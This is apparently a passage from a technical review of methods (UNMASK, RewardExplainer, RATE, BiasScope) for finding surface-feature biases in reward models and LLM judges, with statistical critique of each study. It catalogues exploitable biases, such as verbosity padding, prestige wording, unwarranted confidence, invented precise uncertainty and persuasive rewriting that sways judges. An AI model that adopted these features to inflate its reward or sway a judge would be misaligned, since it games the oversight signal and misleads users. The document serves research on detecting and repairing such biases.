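To test this explanation, Nagilla and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of the solutions, without any activations. It reached an AUC of 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out solutions, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that used only length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer reached 0.70. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no feature that passed the selection test. They conclude that the 0.79 mostly reflects completeness and was measured on the same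 solutions used for fitting.

The word "mostly" is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The 0.70 has a margin of 0.20 either way, and removing the words that mark a final answer barely lowered the text classifier's AUC, so differences in vocabulary or subject could matter as much as completeness. The experiment does show that surface features of the text can separate the groups about as well as anything that requires understanding the reasoning.

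The activations came from an ordinary language model, so the result applies to reward models only by analogy. The same problem could affect any ranking based on preferred and rejected responses, including the one in SAFER. That ranking adds up activations over all the sentences in a response, so a feature can score highly just because preferred responses are longer.

Switching a feature off would show whether a reward model's score depends on it, but not whether the feature represents sound reasoning or a finished answer. To separate the two, a researcher could create counterfactual pairs by deleting the boxed answer from a sound solution, or adding one to an unsound solution, and check whether the feature's activation changes. Nagilla and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

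## UNMASK: separating a pattern in the data from a pattern the model uses

Nagilla and colleagues found that a few surface features of the text, such as a boxed answer, could explain much of what their autoencoder seemed to show. UNMASK, a method that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, searches for such features automatically. Its first stage finds patterns that correlate with a label in a dataset, and its second tests whether a trained model relies on them. Ravuru and Srivastava ran both stages on text classifiers but only the first on preference data.

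### Patterns as executable tests

GPT-4o reads 40 examples at a time and proposes up to five surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short description and a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites the code if it doesn't. In the main experiment, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty code.

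Code gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute to run on a large dataset. Language models detect patterns less reliably. When Ravuru and Srivastava asked three models to detect simple patterns, the best agreed with the code 94% of the time, but only 85% of the time when a pattern combined conditions or involved negation.

The description can still be wrong. One test for film reviews was supposed to require both the word "favorite" and a negative word. But its code accepts the letters "no" anywhere in the text, including inside "know" and "now", so it mostly detects "favorite".

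### Odds ratios and false discoveries

UNMASK uses an odds ratio to measure how strongly a pattern is associated with a label. Suppose a dataset has 250 prompts, each with one preferred and three rejected responses, and a test checks whether a response contains an apology.

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 50 | 50 |
| No apology | 200 | 700 |

The odds that a response with an apology is preferred are 50 to 50, or 1. Without an apology, they are 200 to 700, or about 0.29. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, or 3.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

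With an odds ratio of 3.5, the response here is 2.25 times as likely to win, not 3.5 times, because the probabilities are 50% and 22%. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives an example from a trial of subsidized malaria tests, in which 73.8% of people with the subsidy took a test, compared with 51% of people without it. The odds ratio is 2.7, but the ratio of probabilities is only 1.45.

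Precision and coverage also help in interpreting the results. Precision is the share of examples with the pattern that have the label, here 50%. Coverage is the share of examples with the label that have the pattern, here 50 of 250, or 20%.

Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of getting a table at least this uneven by chance alone, given the same row and column totals. By chance, we would expect about 25 of the 100 apologies to be among the preferred responses, and we would see 50 there less than once in a million times.

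UNMASK uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted patterns to 5%. This procedure is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction described earlier. It ranks the p-values of all m patterns from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k patterns. With 100 patterns, Bonferroni would require a p-value of at most 0.0005 for every pattern, while Benjamini–Hochberg can accept the twentieth-ranked pattern with a p-value of 0.01.

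UNMASK repeats the test on the held-out 30% of the data and requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5. It scores the patterns that pass on odds ratio, coverage and precision, weighted equally, and keeps the ten best that don't overlap too much.

### Editing the pattern out

A high odds ratio shows what a model could have learned. To find out what it did learn, the second stage edits examples and watches the model's prediction:

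1. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label.
2. The pattern's own code confirms that it is gone. If it isn't, GPT-4o tries again.
3. Qwen3-32B works out the label of the edited example without seeing the original label. UNMASK discards the edit if the two differ.
4. The trained model makes a prediction for both versions.

The measure is the shift in the model's prediction:

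Δp = p(edited) − p(original)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the label that goes along with the pattern. If p falls from 80% to 65%, Δp is −15 percentage points. UNMASK concludes that the model uses the pattern if the average change is at least 3 points and statistically significant at the 1% level.

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. But an edit may remove a pattern as the code defines it and still express the same idea in other words. In one published example, the original sentence says "no one knows this construction style", and the edited version says that temples "cannot" take the pagoda form. The code for negation lists "no" and "can't" but not "cannot", so it counts the negation as removed. If a model relies on negation in general, the edited sentence would still contain that cue, and Δp would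 understate the model's reliance on it.

Other errors raise the estimate. GPT-4o removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the shift as an upper bound on the effect of any one of them. The edit may also change things that no pattern describes.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed how large this last error can be in a reward model. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant, and GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest that opening vowels lower the reward. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, as Bharadwaj and colleagues also do, correctly shows no effect. This works if the rewriter makes the same incidental changes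 in both directions and those changes add to the reward independently of the attribute. UNMASK compares each edit with the original, so it doesn't cancel out these incidental changes.

### What the classifiers used

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, after training them on MNLI. Each example in this dataset is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had found shortcuts in MNLI, so the test could show whether the pipeline finds known shortcuts. It found ten patterns, including the two best-known ones. Pairs that share words tend to be labeled as implication, and pairs with negation tend to be labeled as contradiction. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and these results were the same in all three training runs of each model. The table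 lists four of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Δp for BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There" or "is" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

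The odds ratio did not reliably indicate what the models had learned. BERT and RoBERTa trained on the same data, so no statistic of that data could have predicted that RoBERTa would ignore three patterns BERT used.

Ravuru and Srivastava treat the last row as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that the model uses a pattern, but this result is uncertain because the pattern is rare and they had only 27 edited pairs to test it on. BERT's average shift was larger for this pattern than for two patterns that passed the test, including the one in the row above. With so few pairs, a test would usually miss an effect of this size, so the verdict should be "not shown" instead of "not used".

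On film reviews, the first stage found words such as "terrible" and "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5 on two datasets. Thirteen of the 20 patterns had enough examples for the second stage's causal test, which rejected all 13 as patterns BERT uses. The average shift was under 1 point. But when GPT-4o removes "terrible" from a review, the rest of the text is still negative and BERT still classifies it that way, so the test doesn't show that BERT's predictions don't depend on words of praise and blame. The result comes from a single training run.

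On a dataset of online comments, by contrast, both models used all ten patterns to predict that a comment was toxic. Most of the patterns were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation.

### Repairing the classifiers

The patterns can also guide retraining. The most successful repair on MNLI trains a simple model on the patterns alone and combines its predictions with BERT's, so BERT gains little from learning the same patterns. It also reweights the examples so that each pattern is less correlated with its label.

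Ravuru and Srivastava measured the effect on HANS, a test in which shared words often point to the wrong answer. BERT's accuracy rose by 12.58 points, from 52.4% (close to guessing) to 65.0%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions barely changed.

Much of the improvement doesn't require UNMASK's search. Using a version of the repair without reweighting, the researchers compared UNMASK's patterns with single words chosen by counting how often each word occurs with each label. BERT reached 63.8% with UNMASK's patterns and 60.5% with the words. The 60.5% result comes from one training run, and UNMASK's results varied by about 4 points between runs, so the difference could be chance.

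The causal test added little to the repairs. On the online comments, leaving out the one pattern that failed a stricter version of the test raised BERT's accuracy on its worst group of comments from 70.7% to 71.8%, well within the variation between runs. The test is useful mainly for diagnosis. Without it, a developer would have a list of ten patterns for RoBERTa and no way to know that the model may not use four of them.

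### Preference data without a reward model

Ravuru and Srivastava then applied the first stage separately to each of the six parts of *RewardBench 2*, the test of reward models on which Movva and colleagues measured their repair. The last column gives the score of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model in which Wang and colleagues found the triple-space bias.

| Part | Significant patterns | Example, and the responses it marks | Odds ratio | Skywork score |
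|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 163 | Over 300 words: rejected | 6.39 | 98.4% |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal of a request for personal information: preferred | 161 | 96.7% |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headings: preferred | 2.83 | 84.6% |
| Ties (several right answers) | 195 | Much longer than the prompt: rejected | 2.0 | 81.2% |
| Math | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step": preferred | 22.7 | 77.6% |
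| Precise instruction following | 0 of 95 | None | – | 66.3% |

This search did not use a reward model. The odds ratios describe how the benchmark's right and wrong answers differ, and the MNLI results show that a model may or may not use such a difference. Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that the pipeline "recovers known reward-model biases" is therefore stronger than the experiment supports.

UNMASK connects its length finding in the ties data with the discovery by Singhal and colleagues that reward models favor long answers. But long answers in the ties data are more likely to be wrong. In the focus data, both long answers and answers with bullet points are more likely to be wrong. On these questions, the benchmark therefore penalizes reward models with the familiar biases towards length and lists.

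How the benchmark's makers built each part explains much of the table. In the safety part, they paired one refusal with three answers that comply, so refusal is the right answer by design, whether or not a preference for refusing counts as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the odds ratio of 161 to apologetic refusals, but their full list gives that ratio for refusals of requests for personal information. The ratio for apologetic language in general was 25.5.

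The figure of 161 is also less exact than it appears. Every held-out response with this pattern was preferred, so the table contains a zero and a plain odds ratio would be infinite. Statisticians often add 0.5 to each cell to avoid this. With that adjustment, 22 preferred responses and no rejected ones, out of 540, would give 161.

In the math questions, the preferred answer is the correct one, so the phrase about solving a problem step by step correlates with correctness. The phrase may just be a habit of a language model that is good at math. Ravuru and Srivastava's interpretation, that the benchmark rewards the phrase over correctness, doesn't fit how its makers chose the answers.

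In the part on precise instruction following, each prompt has its own constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and a program checks which response follows it. A pattern that marks the right answer to one prompt therefore doesn't help with the next. The same language model also writes all four responses to a prompt, which removes many differences in style. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether this part has no surface patterns or only patterns their code can't express.

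The Skywork model scored highest on focus and safety, where surface patterns were common, and lowest on precise instruction following, where there were none. The model may have relied on these patterns, but it could equally be that staying on topic is easier to judge than obeying an unusual constraint. Removing the patterns from the responses and scoring them again would help separate these explanations.

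Reber and colleagues tested several reward models this way for attributes they had chosen in advance. Comparing average scores with and without the attribute gave much larger effects than double rewriting did for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller effects for sentiment. The researchers suggest that much of the apparent bias towards length comes from comparing averages. The model that Junsoo Park and colleagues had retrained to remove known biases improved less on length than the comparison of averages indicated, and may have begun to penalize complexity.

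### What code can and cannot express

An executable test can count words, headings or list items, look for a phrase, compare the length of a response with that of its prompt, or combine several of these conditions. It would detect "goblin" or triple spaces without error. But tests that differ only in their threshold count as separate patterns, so "over 300 words" and "over 350 words" are two of the 163 patterns in the focus data.

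A line of code can't determine whether a quotation is invented, whether praise is sincere or whether an answer gives in to the user's opinion. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that UNMASK can't detect shortcuts that depend on meaning, topic or style. A test for phrases such as "you're right" would catch some sycophantic answers, but also many in which the user is right.

The proposal step also limits the search, because GPT-4o must find a pattern in at least a few of the examples it reads before proposing it. UNMASK, like Wang and colleagues' search, will therefore seldom propose a rare attribute, even one its code could count easily.

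## RewardExplainer: training a model to explain reward scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model, the explainer, to describe patterns in plain language, whereas UNMASK writes them as code. The explainer reads two responses to the same prompt and writes an explanation of why one scored higher. The researchers test each explanation by editing the responses, then train the explainer on the results. Each reward model needs its own explainer, which can describe new pairs after training without running the tests again.

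### How the explainer learns

1. **Imitate.** GPT-4o reads 4,825 scored pairs and writes short statements about why one response scored higher. The explainer learns to write similar statements.
2. **Propose.** The explainer reads 4,000 pairs and answers four times for each, which gives a varied set of statements.
3. **Check.** A language model checks that the higher-scoring response shows the stated behavior and the other doesn't, or shows much less of it. It also quotes the phrases that show it.
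4. **Edit both ways.** GPT-5.4-mini adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A statement passes if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score, by any amount.
5. **Retrain.** DPO trains the explainer to prefer the statements that passed to an equal number that failed.

In one example, a user asks which of three animals are predators and which are prey. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave a labeled list 5.13 points and a one-sentence answer 1.45. The explainer's first statement was "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." Adding labels to the sentence raised its score by 1.21, and removing them from the list lowered its score by 0.78, so the statement passed. Both changes are much smaller than the 3.68-point gap between the two answers, so labels explain only part of it.

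### How often the statements hold up

He and colleagues tested the explainers on 300 new pairs, with three statements for each. In one baseline, GPT-4o wrote the statements directly. The other baseline came from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024). That method rewrites responses along 15 fixed attributes, such as clarity, neutrality and verbosity, and checks whether the reward model's preference reverses. For the comparison, GPT-4o chose three of the 15 attributes for each pair.

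The table gives the share of statements that passed in both directions. The last two columns show the best of three explainers, which range from 4 to 12 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Fixed attributes | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 21% | 36% | 33% | 48% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 40% | 45% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 28% | 41% |

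More than half of the best explainer's statements still fail, but retraining on the test results puts the explainer ahead of GPT-4o, which wrote its first examples. The improvement is also stable, with between 42.9% and 44.5% of statements passing in three training runs of one explainer for RM-Mistral.

Most of the failed statements probably describe a real difference between the responses. In a separate test, an LLM judge read one statement and the two responses in random order, then chose the response that fit the statement better. With statements from one of the FsfairX explainers, the judge chose the higher-scoring response 92% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4o's statements. But two responses usually differ in many ways, and most of those differences may not affect the reward model's score.

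The low figures for fixed attributes need some caution because statements that drop out at the checking step apparently count as failures. The published shares for the FsfairX explainers match counts out of all 900 statements (436 of 900 for the best one), not just those that passed the check. Both responses in a pair will often be clear or relevant, and a broad attribute like clarity would then drop out before any edit. That failure would be weak evidence about whether clarity affects the reward model's scores.

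### Six suspected biases in RM-Mistral-7B

A statement that passes may describe a good quality in an answer. When He and colleagues grouped the statements from 100 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, they got 15 general preferences, including one for breaking a solution into steps. The list also includes preferences for answers that avoid digression and for answers that expand beyond the question. Both may be right for different prompts, but the summary doesn't show which applies when.

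To count as a suspected bias, a statement must pass in both directions and come from a pair on which the reward model disagrees with the human label. GPT-5.5 then groups and filters the statements that remain. Starting from 50 pairs, this produced six suspected biases in RM-Mistral:

| Suspected bias | What the response does |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the same content at greater length |
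| Polished prestige style | Uses formal or technical wording to seem more expert |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates the user's details, constraints or feelings |
| Scope broadening | Adds related uses that the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Sounds more certain or urgent than the content warrants |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds precise ranges or caveats to seem well calibrated |

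The researchers illustrate the last one with a question about a model's expected accuracy. The plain answer gives an estimate of about 70%. The rewritten answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate, a figure with no basis in the prompt.

The human label records which response people prefer, not whether they like a particular behavior. If people prefer a plain correct answer to a wrong one with numbered steps, and the reward model prefers the wrong one, "uses numbered steps" could pass both tests and become a suspected bias, even though people may like numbered steps. The rule also misses a bias toward padding whenever the padded answer is the better one, because the reward model and the label then agree. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided both problems by asking people to compare two versions of the same response, with three judgments on each of 100 pairs for every bias.

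There is also little evidence for the six. If RM-Mistral disagreed with people on 30% of the 50 pairs, the whole list would come from 15 pairs.

The search also included some hints about what to look for. GPT-4o's instructions for the imitation step suggested possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence. About a fifth of the training pairs came from two datasets related to reward hacking, one of them Bharadwaj and colleagues' collection of five known biases. Finding padding, prestige style and assertiveness is therefore weak evidence that the explainer can find shortcuts no one had thought of. Finding scope broadening and quantified uncertainty is better evidence, although Leng and colleagues had already shown that reward models favor high confidence scores.

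### Retraining the reward models

He and colleagues then used the suspected biases found in each reward model to repair it. For each bias, they took 500 preference pairs and had GPT-4o insert the bias into the rejected response. They kept a pair only if a second GPT-4o call found the bias in the rejected response alone and still judged the preferred response better. For RM-Mistral, 775 of about 3,000 pairs passed this check and a length filter. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and trained the reward model further. As a control, they trained another copy on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary.

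They measured the effect on two tests of bias and one of general ability:

- RewardHackBench, by Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, pairs good responses with flawed ones that have a similar length and structure. The flaws include invented authority, missing steps in an argument and answers to a different question. Two of its authors also worked on RewardExplainer.
- JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, introduces 12 types of bias, such as false citations or an emotional tone. It counts only comparisons that the judge got right beforehand, which separates bias from ordinary mistakes.
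- JudgeBench tests general ability to tell better responses from worse ones.

| Reward model | Further training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | With bias pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | With bias pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
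| Skywork | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | With bias pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. RM-Mistral's accuracy on off-topic answers, for example, rose from 47% to 74%, but ordinary pairs alone raised it to 69%. Skywork's advantage over the control on this benchmark was four of 967 test pairs. The bias pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where they produced most of the improvement in FsfairX and RM-Mistral. This is expected, because a language model built both JudgeBiasBench and the bias pairs by inserting surface features into responses.

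General ability changed little. RM-Mistral lost 1.3 points on JudgeBench, but its control lost 1.9.

### A rewrite changes more than the researcher asked for

Every test in this method depends on an edit, and the published examples show that an edit can change more than the behavior being tested. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the explainer's statement was that the better response answers directly before giving context. To add this behavior to the weaker response, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the original response was muddled and suggested that cattle have wings, so the edit also supplied a clear, correct answer.

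The opposite edit, which was cleaner, moved the answer from the beginning of the stronger response to the end. That response's score fell by 1.31, less than half as much as the other response's score had risen.

Another prompt asks why waves are always on land. The rewriter added a request for clarification by replacing an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with a question about which waves the user meant, and the score rose by 2.47. Removing the equivalent request from the stronger response lowered its score by only 0.31, so most of the gain may have come from deleting the question about the moon.

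An LLM judge rated how minimal the edits in this set were, giving averages of 9.6 out of 10 for additions and 9.3 for removals. High ratings therefore don't rule out side effects large enough to change a test's result.

Editing in both directions gives some protection. Suppose any rewrite adds c points because it polishes the text, and the behavior itself adds e points. Adding the behavior then changes the score by c + e, and removing it changes the score by c − e. The statement passes only if e is greater than |c|. A behavior with no effect (e = 0) can't pass, whatever the value of c, but a behavior that adds 0.2 points will also fail if the polish adds 0.5.

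This protection disappears if editing tends to improve weak responses and damage strong ones, because the method always adds to the weaker response and removes from the stronger. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when language models rewrote 120 scientific papers and other models reviewed them, low ratings tended to rise and high ratings tended to fall. Part of that may be random variation between reviews, which a reward model wouldn't show because it normally gives the same text the same score. But the pattern could still occur with a reward model, since a poor answer has more faults that a rewriter might fix by accident and a good one has more strengths that a rewriter might damage.

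Neutral edits would show how large the problem is. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a language model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, so the first figure isn't evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. With the same approach, they did confirm a gender bias in how models guess people's occupations from biographies. He and colleagues don't report how often a neutral paraphrase of both responses would pass their two-way test, so it's unclear how far above chance 48% is.

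Wang and colleagues' use of three rewriters guards against the quirks of one, but not against habits that all three share.

### RATE: rewriting twice so that the errors cancel

RATE, which Reber and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, is based on the double rewriting described earlier. Its estimate never uses the original response's score.

Let R be the reward, y the original response, and Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) its rewrites with and without the attribute. If y has the attribute, its estimated effect is

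R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

If y lacks the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

RATE averages these estimates over all responses in the dataset.

For example, suppose a friendly tone adds 0.5 points to the reward score. The rewriter also fixes typos the first time it handles a response, which adds another 1.0.

| Original response | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from RATE |
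|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 2.0 | 2.5 (neutral) | 3.0 (friendly) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Neutral | 1.5 | 3.0 (friendly) | 2.5 (neutral) | +1.5 | +0.5 |

RATE gives the correct average of 0.5 for any mixture of friendly and neutral responses. The single-rewrite column also averages 0.5 when there are equal numbers of each, because its errors cancel. If 80% of the responses are friendly, its average becomes 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1.5 = −0.1, which suggests that a friendly tone slightly lowers the reward.

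Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit and add to the attribute's effect. To test the method, they used a classifier of positive and negative film reviews as the reward model, because length should hardly affect its output. They then selected reviews so that the long ones were increasingly positive. The length effect estimated from single rewrites became more and more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

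RATE's published rewrites also include cases that break the first condition. When asked to make a response about a criminal justice degree negative in tone, GPT-4o changed what the degree "is able to" do into what it "is unable to" do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the response positive again. RATE attributes the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to tone, although the factual claims also changed. It would have the same problem with the cattle response if removing the direct opening also removed the clear answer.

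More data wouldn't solve this. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses rewrites to correct the shared biases of a panel of LLM judges and derives an upper limit on the error of its bias estimate. Additional pairs reduce the part due to sampling, but not the part due to systematic faults in the rewrites. Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and making the instructions more precise. They also leave out datasets where the attribute makes little sense. For instance, one rewrite turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square."

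RATE measures only attributes that someone has named in advance, because using it requires knowing which responses have the attribute and how to tell the rewriter to change it. An explainer could supply the names. The rewriter would add a behavior to the weaker response and then remove it, and the reward model would compare the two edited versions. The one extra rewrite per test would cost little. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

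## BiasScope: finding unknown biases in AI judges

Many of the searches described so far use an LLM judge to stand in for people or to check an edit. Judges also supply reward signals for training in alignment and preference learning, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. If a judge tends to favor confident answers, a reward model trained on its labels can learn that bias as if it were a human preference.

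Most studies of AI judges have started from a list of biases to check. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, named 12 possible biases and measured each one. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, looked for biases that no one had named. They ask a judge to explain its mistakes, then use a second language model to look for biases in the explanations. *BiasScope* appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

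### From a mistake to a named bias

The second model, called the teacher, is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The search begins with seven known biases: towards length, position, cited authority, emotional tone, answers attributed to well-known models, text described as revised, and correct conclusions with faulty reasoning.

1. **Inject.** For each of the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the teacher rewrites the rejected response to display one bias drawn at random from the list. It has instructions to keep the final answer the same.
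2. **Collect mistakes.** The judge compares the two responses and gives its reasoning. The search keeps the pairs in which it chose the rejected response.
3. **Explain further.** The judge reads its own reasoning and explains in more detail why its choice was better. It doesn't learn that the choice was wrong.
4. **Name.** The teacher reads all of this, decides whether a cognitive bias caused the mistake, and writes a name and definition. It then discards candidates that resemble biases already on the list.
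5. **Test.** The teacher injects each new bias into the rejected responses of JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs with one correct and one subtly wrong answer. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

The search repeats these steps for up to four rounds.

### Results for seven judges

| Judge | Biases accepted | Error rate, original pairs | Average error rate, biases injected | Rise (points) |
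|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% | 4.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% | 4.7 |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% | 5.8 |

The average rise was 6.9 points, and the largest was in mathematics (11.1 points), where the judges had made the fewest errors. Lai and colleagues give two examples of the biases. Judges with novelty bias overvalue new or unusual information, and judges with exact match bias favor answers that repeat the source text word for word, even when other answers are equally good.

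The larger Qwen2.5 models had fewer accepted biases, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign that stronger models are less affected. But the average rise in error rate was greater for the largest model (10.1 points) than for the smallest (4.5 points). The smallest model was close to guessing, with an error rate near 50%, so it had few sound verdicts for a bias to overturn.

The number of biases found also depends on how the search is run. When the researchers ran one round on a different dataset, they found 12 biases in Mistral using a quarter of the data and 27 using all of it. For the same Llama judge, they found 29 biases with the usual teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with GPT-OSS-20B. Some of the listed biases overlap. In the smallest Qwen model, for example, "action bias" and "actionable bias" both favor specific instructions over cautious advice. The 14 biases in Qwen3-8B include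 length bias, which was already on the starting list.

### Longer answers, altered answers and persuasive rewriting

As with RewardExplainer's edits, a rewrite may change more than the named bias, such as by accidentally correcting a wrong answer. Lai and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to compare the final answers in each pair, and it found matches in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. This difference of about 2 points is well below every judge's average rise, but the rise for some individual biases was no larger than that.

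Length is a more serious problem. On RewardBench, rewriting made the responses about 30% longer, even though the teacher was told to control length. The researchers therefore shortened the rewritten responses to roughly the length of the originals and retested two judges.

| Rejected responses | Llama error rate | Mistral error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Rewritten with various biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
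| Rewritten with various biases, then cut | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Rewritten with length bias only | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Rewritten with length bias only, then cut | 24.6% | 29.9% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that length does not explain the whole rise in errors, because the responses with various biases still caused more errors than the originals after being cut. But cutting reduced the average rise from about 21 points to 2. Cutting can also damage a response, which may be why the padded responses did worse than the originals once cut. Compared with the cut padded responses, the other biases add 3.3 points for Llama and 6.2 for Mistral. By either comparison, removing the extra text removes most of the rise, whether the judges had responded to its length or its content.

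The teacher may also make any wrong answer more convincing, because it is told to aim for "clarity, logical flow, persuasiveness" whichever bias is being tested. For the smallest Qwen model, the search accepted both a simplification bias and a complexity bias. A judge could favor simple explanations on some questions and complex ones on others, but persuasive rewriting would also produce this result.

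*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) shows that an explanation can mislead AI judges without being deliberately persuasive. The 14 judges it tested, which handle images as well as text, rejected wrong answers 12.7 points less often when the answer came with a plain explanation, and 12.5 points less often when the explanation was deliberately persuasive.

A neutral rewrite, with the same instructions but no bias to inject, would measure this effect, but Lai and colleagues don't report one. They argue that if the teacher were the source of false biases, a weaker teacher should produce more of them, and the weaker one they tested produced fewer. But a weaker teacher may also write less convincing text, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of the rewriting.

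### Any rise in error counts

The search has no significance test, so a bias with no effect would pass about half the time. Chance is as likely to raise the error rate as to lower it. In the detailed results for Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing", the idea that good behavior excuses bad behavior, raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. The error rate on the unchanged pairs varied between rounds from 36.6% to 37.1%, so the same result would have failed in the third round.

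In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues use McNemar's test to compare how many verdicts change from right to wrong with how many change from wrong to right. When they injected nine types of bias into pairs judged by the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 288 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right. The error rate rose by 1.5 points across 3,004 pairs, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

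Most of the biases in Qwen3-8B would probably pass such a test. If an injection changed 100 of the 620 verdicts, a rise of about 3.5 points would be significant at the 5% level, before any correction for multiple tests. Twelve of the 14 biases produced larger rises. The test would show that the rewritten responses mislead the judge, but not that the named bias is the reason.

The average rise of 6.9 points is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the same pairs that decided which biases to accept.

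Some entries describe a lack of skill rather than a preference. "Numerical bias", accepted for Qwen3-8B, is a tendency to make or favor errors in calculation. Zhou and colleagues call such failures judgment errors, and they include one of BiasScope's seven starting biases, overlooking faulty reasoning. In their example, a response says that the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 is 36, and a judge that prefers this response has failed at arithmetic.

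### How far the search gets from its starting list

BiasScope starts with seven biases named by people, so it extends a list rather than working without one. To test how much the list matters, Lai and colleagues replaced it with five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes, and ran one round of the search on three judges. The search still found mostly general biases, including preferences for complexity, familiarity and attractive formatting, so the starting list doesn't confine it to similar biases.

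BiasScope's search found almost no social biases, but it discards candidates that resemble its starting list, so it would have removed most of them. The result is therefore weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that judges are largely unaffected by social biases. Zhou and colleagues found that adding a statement of the author's gender or race to the better response overturned 15% to 55% of correct verdicts by seven reward models.

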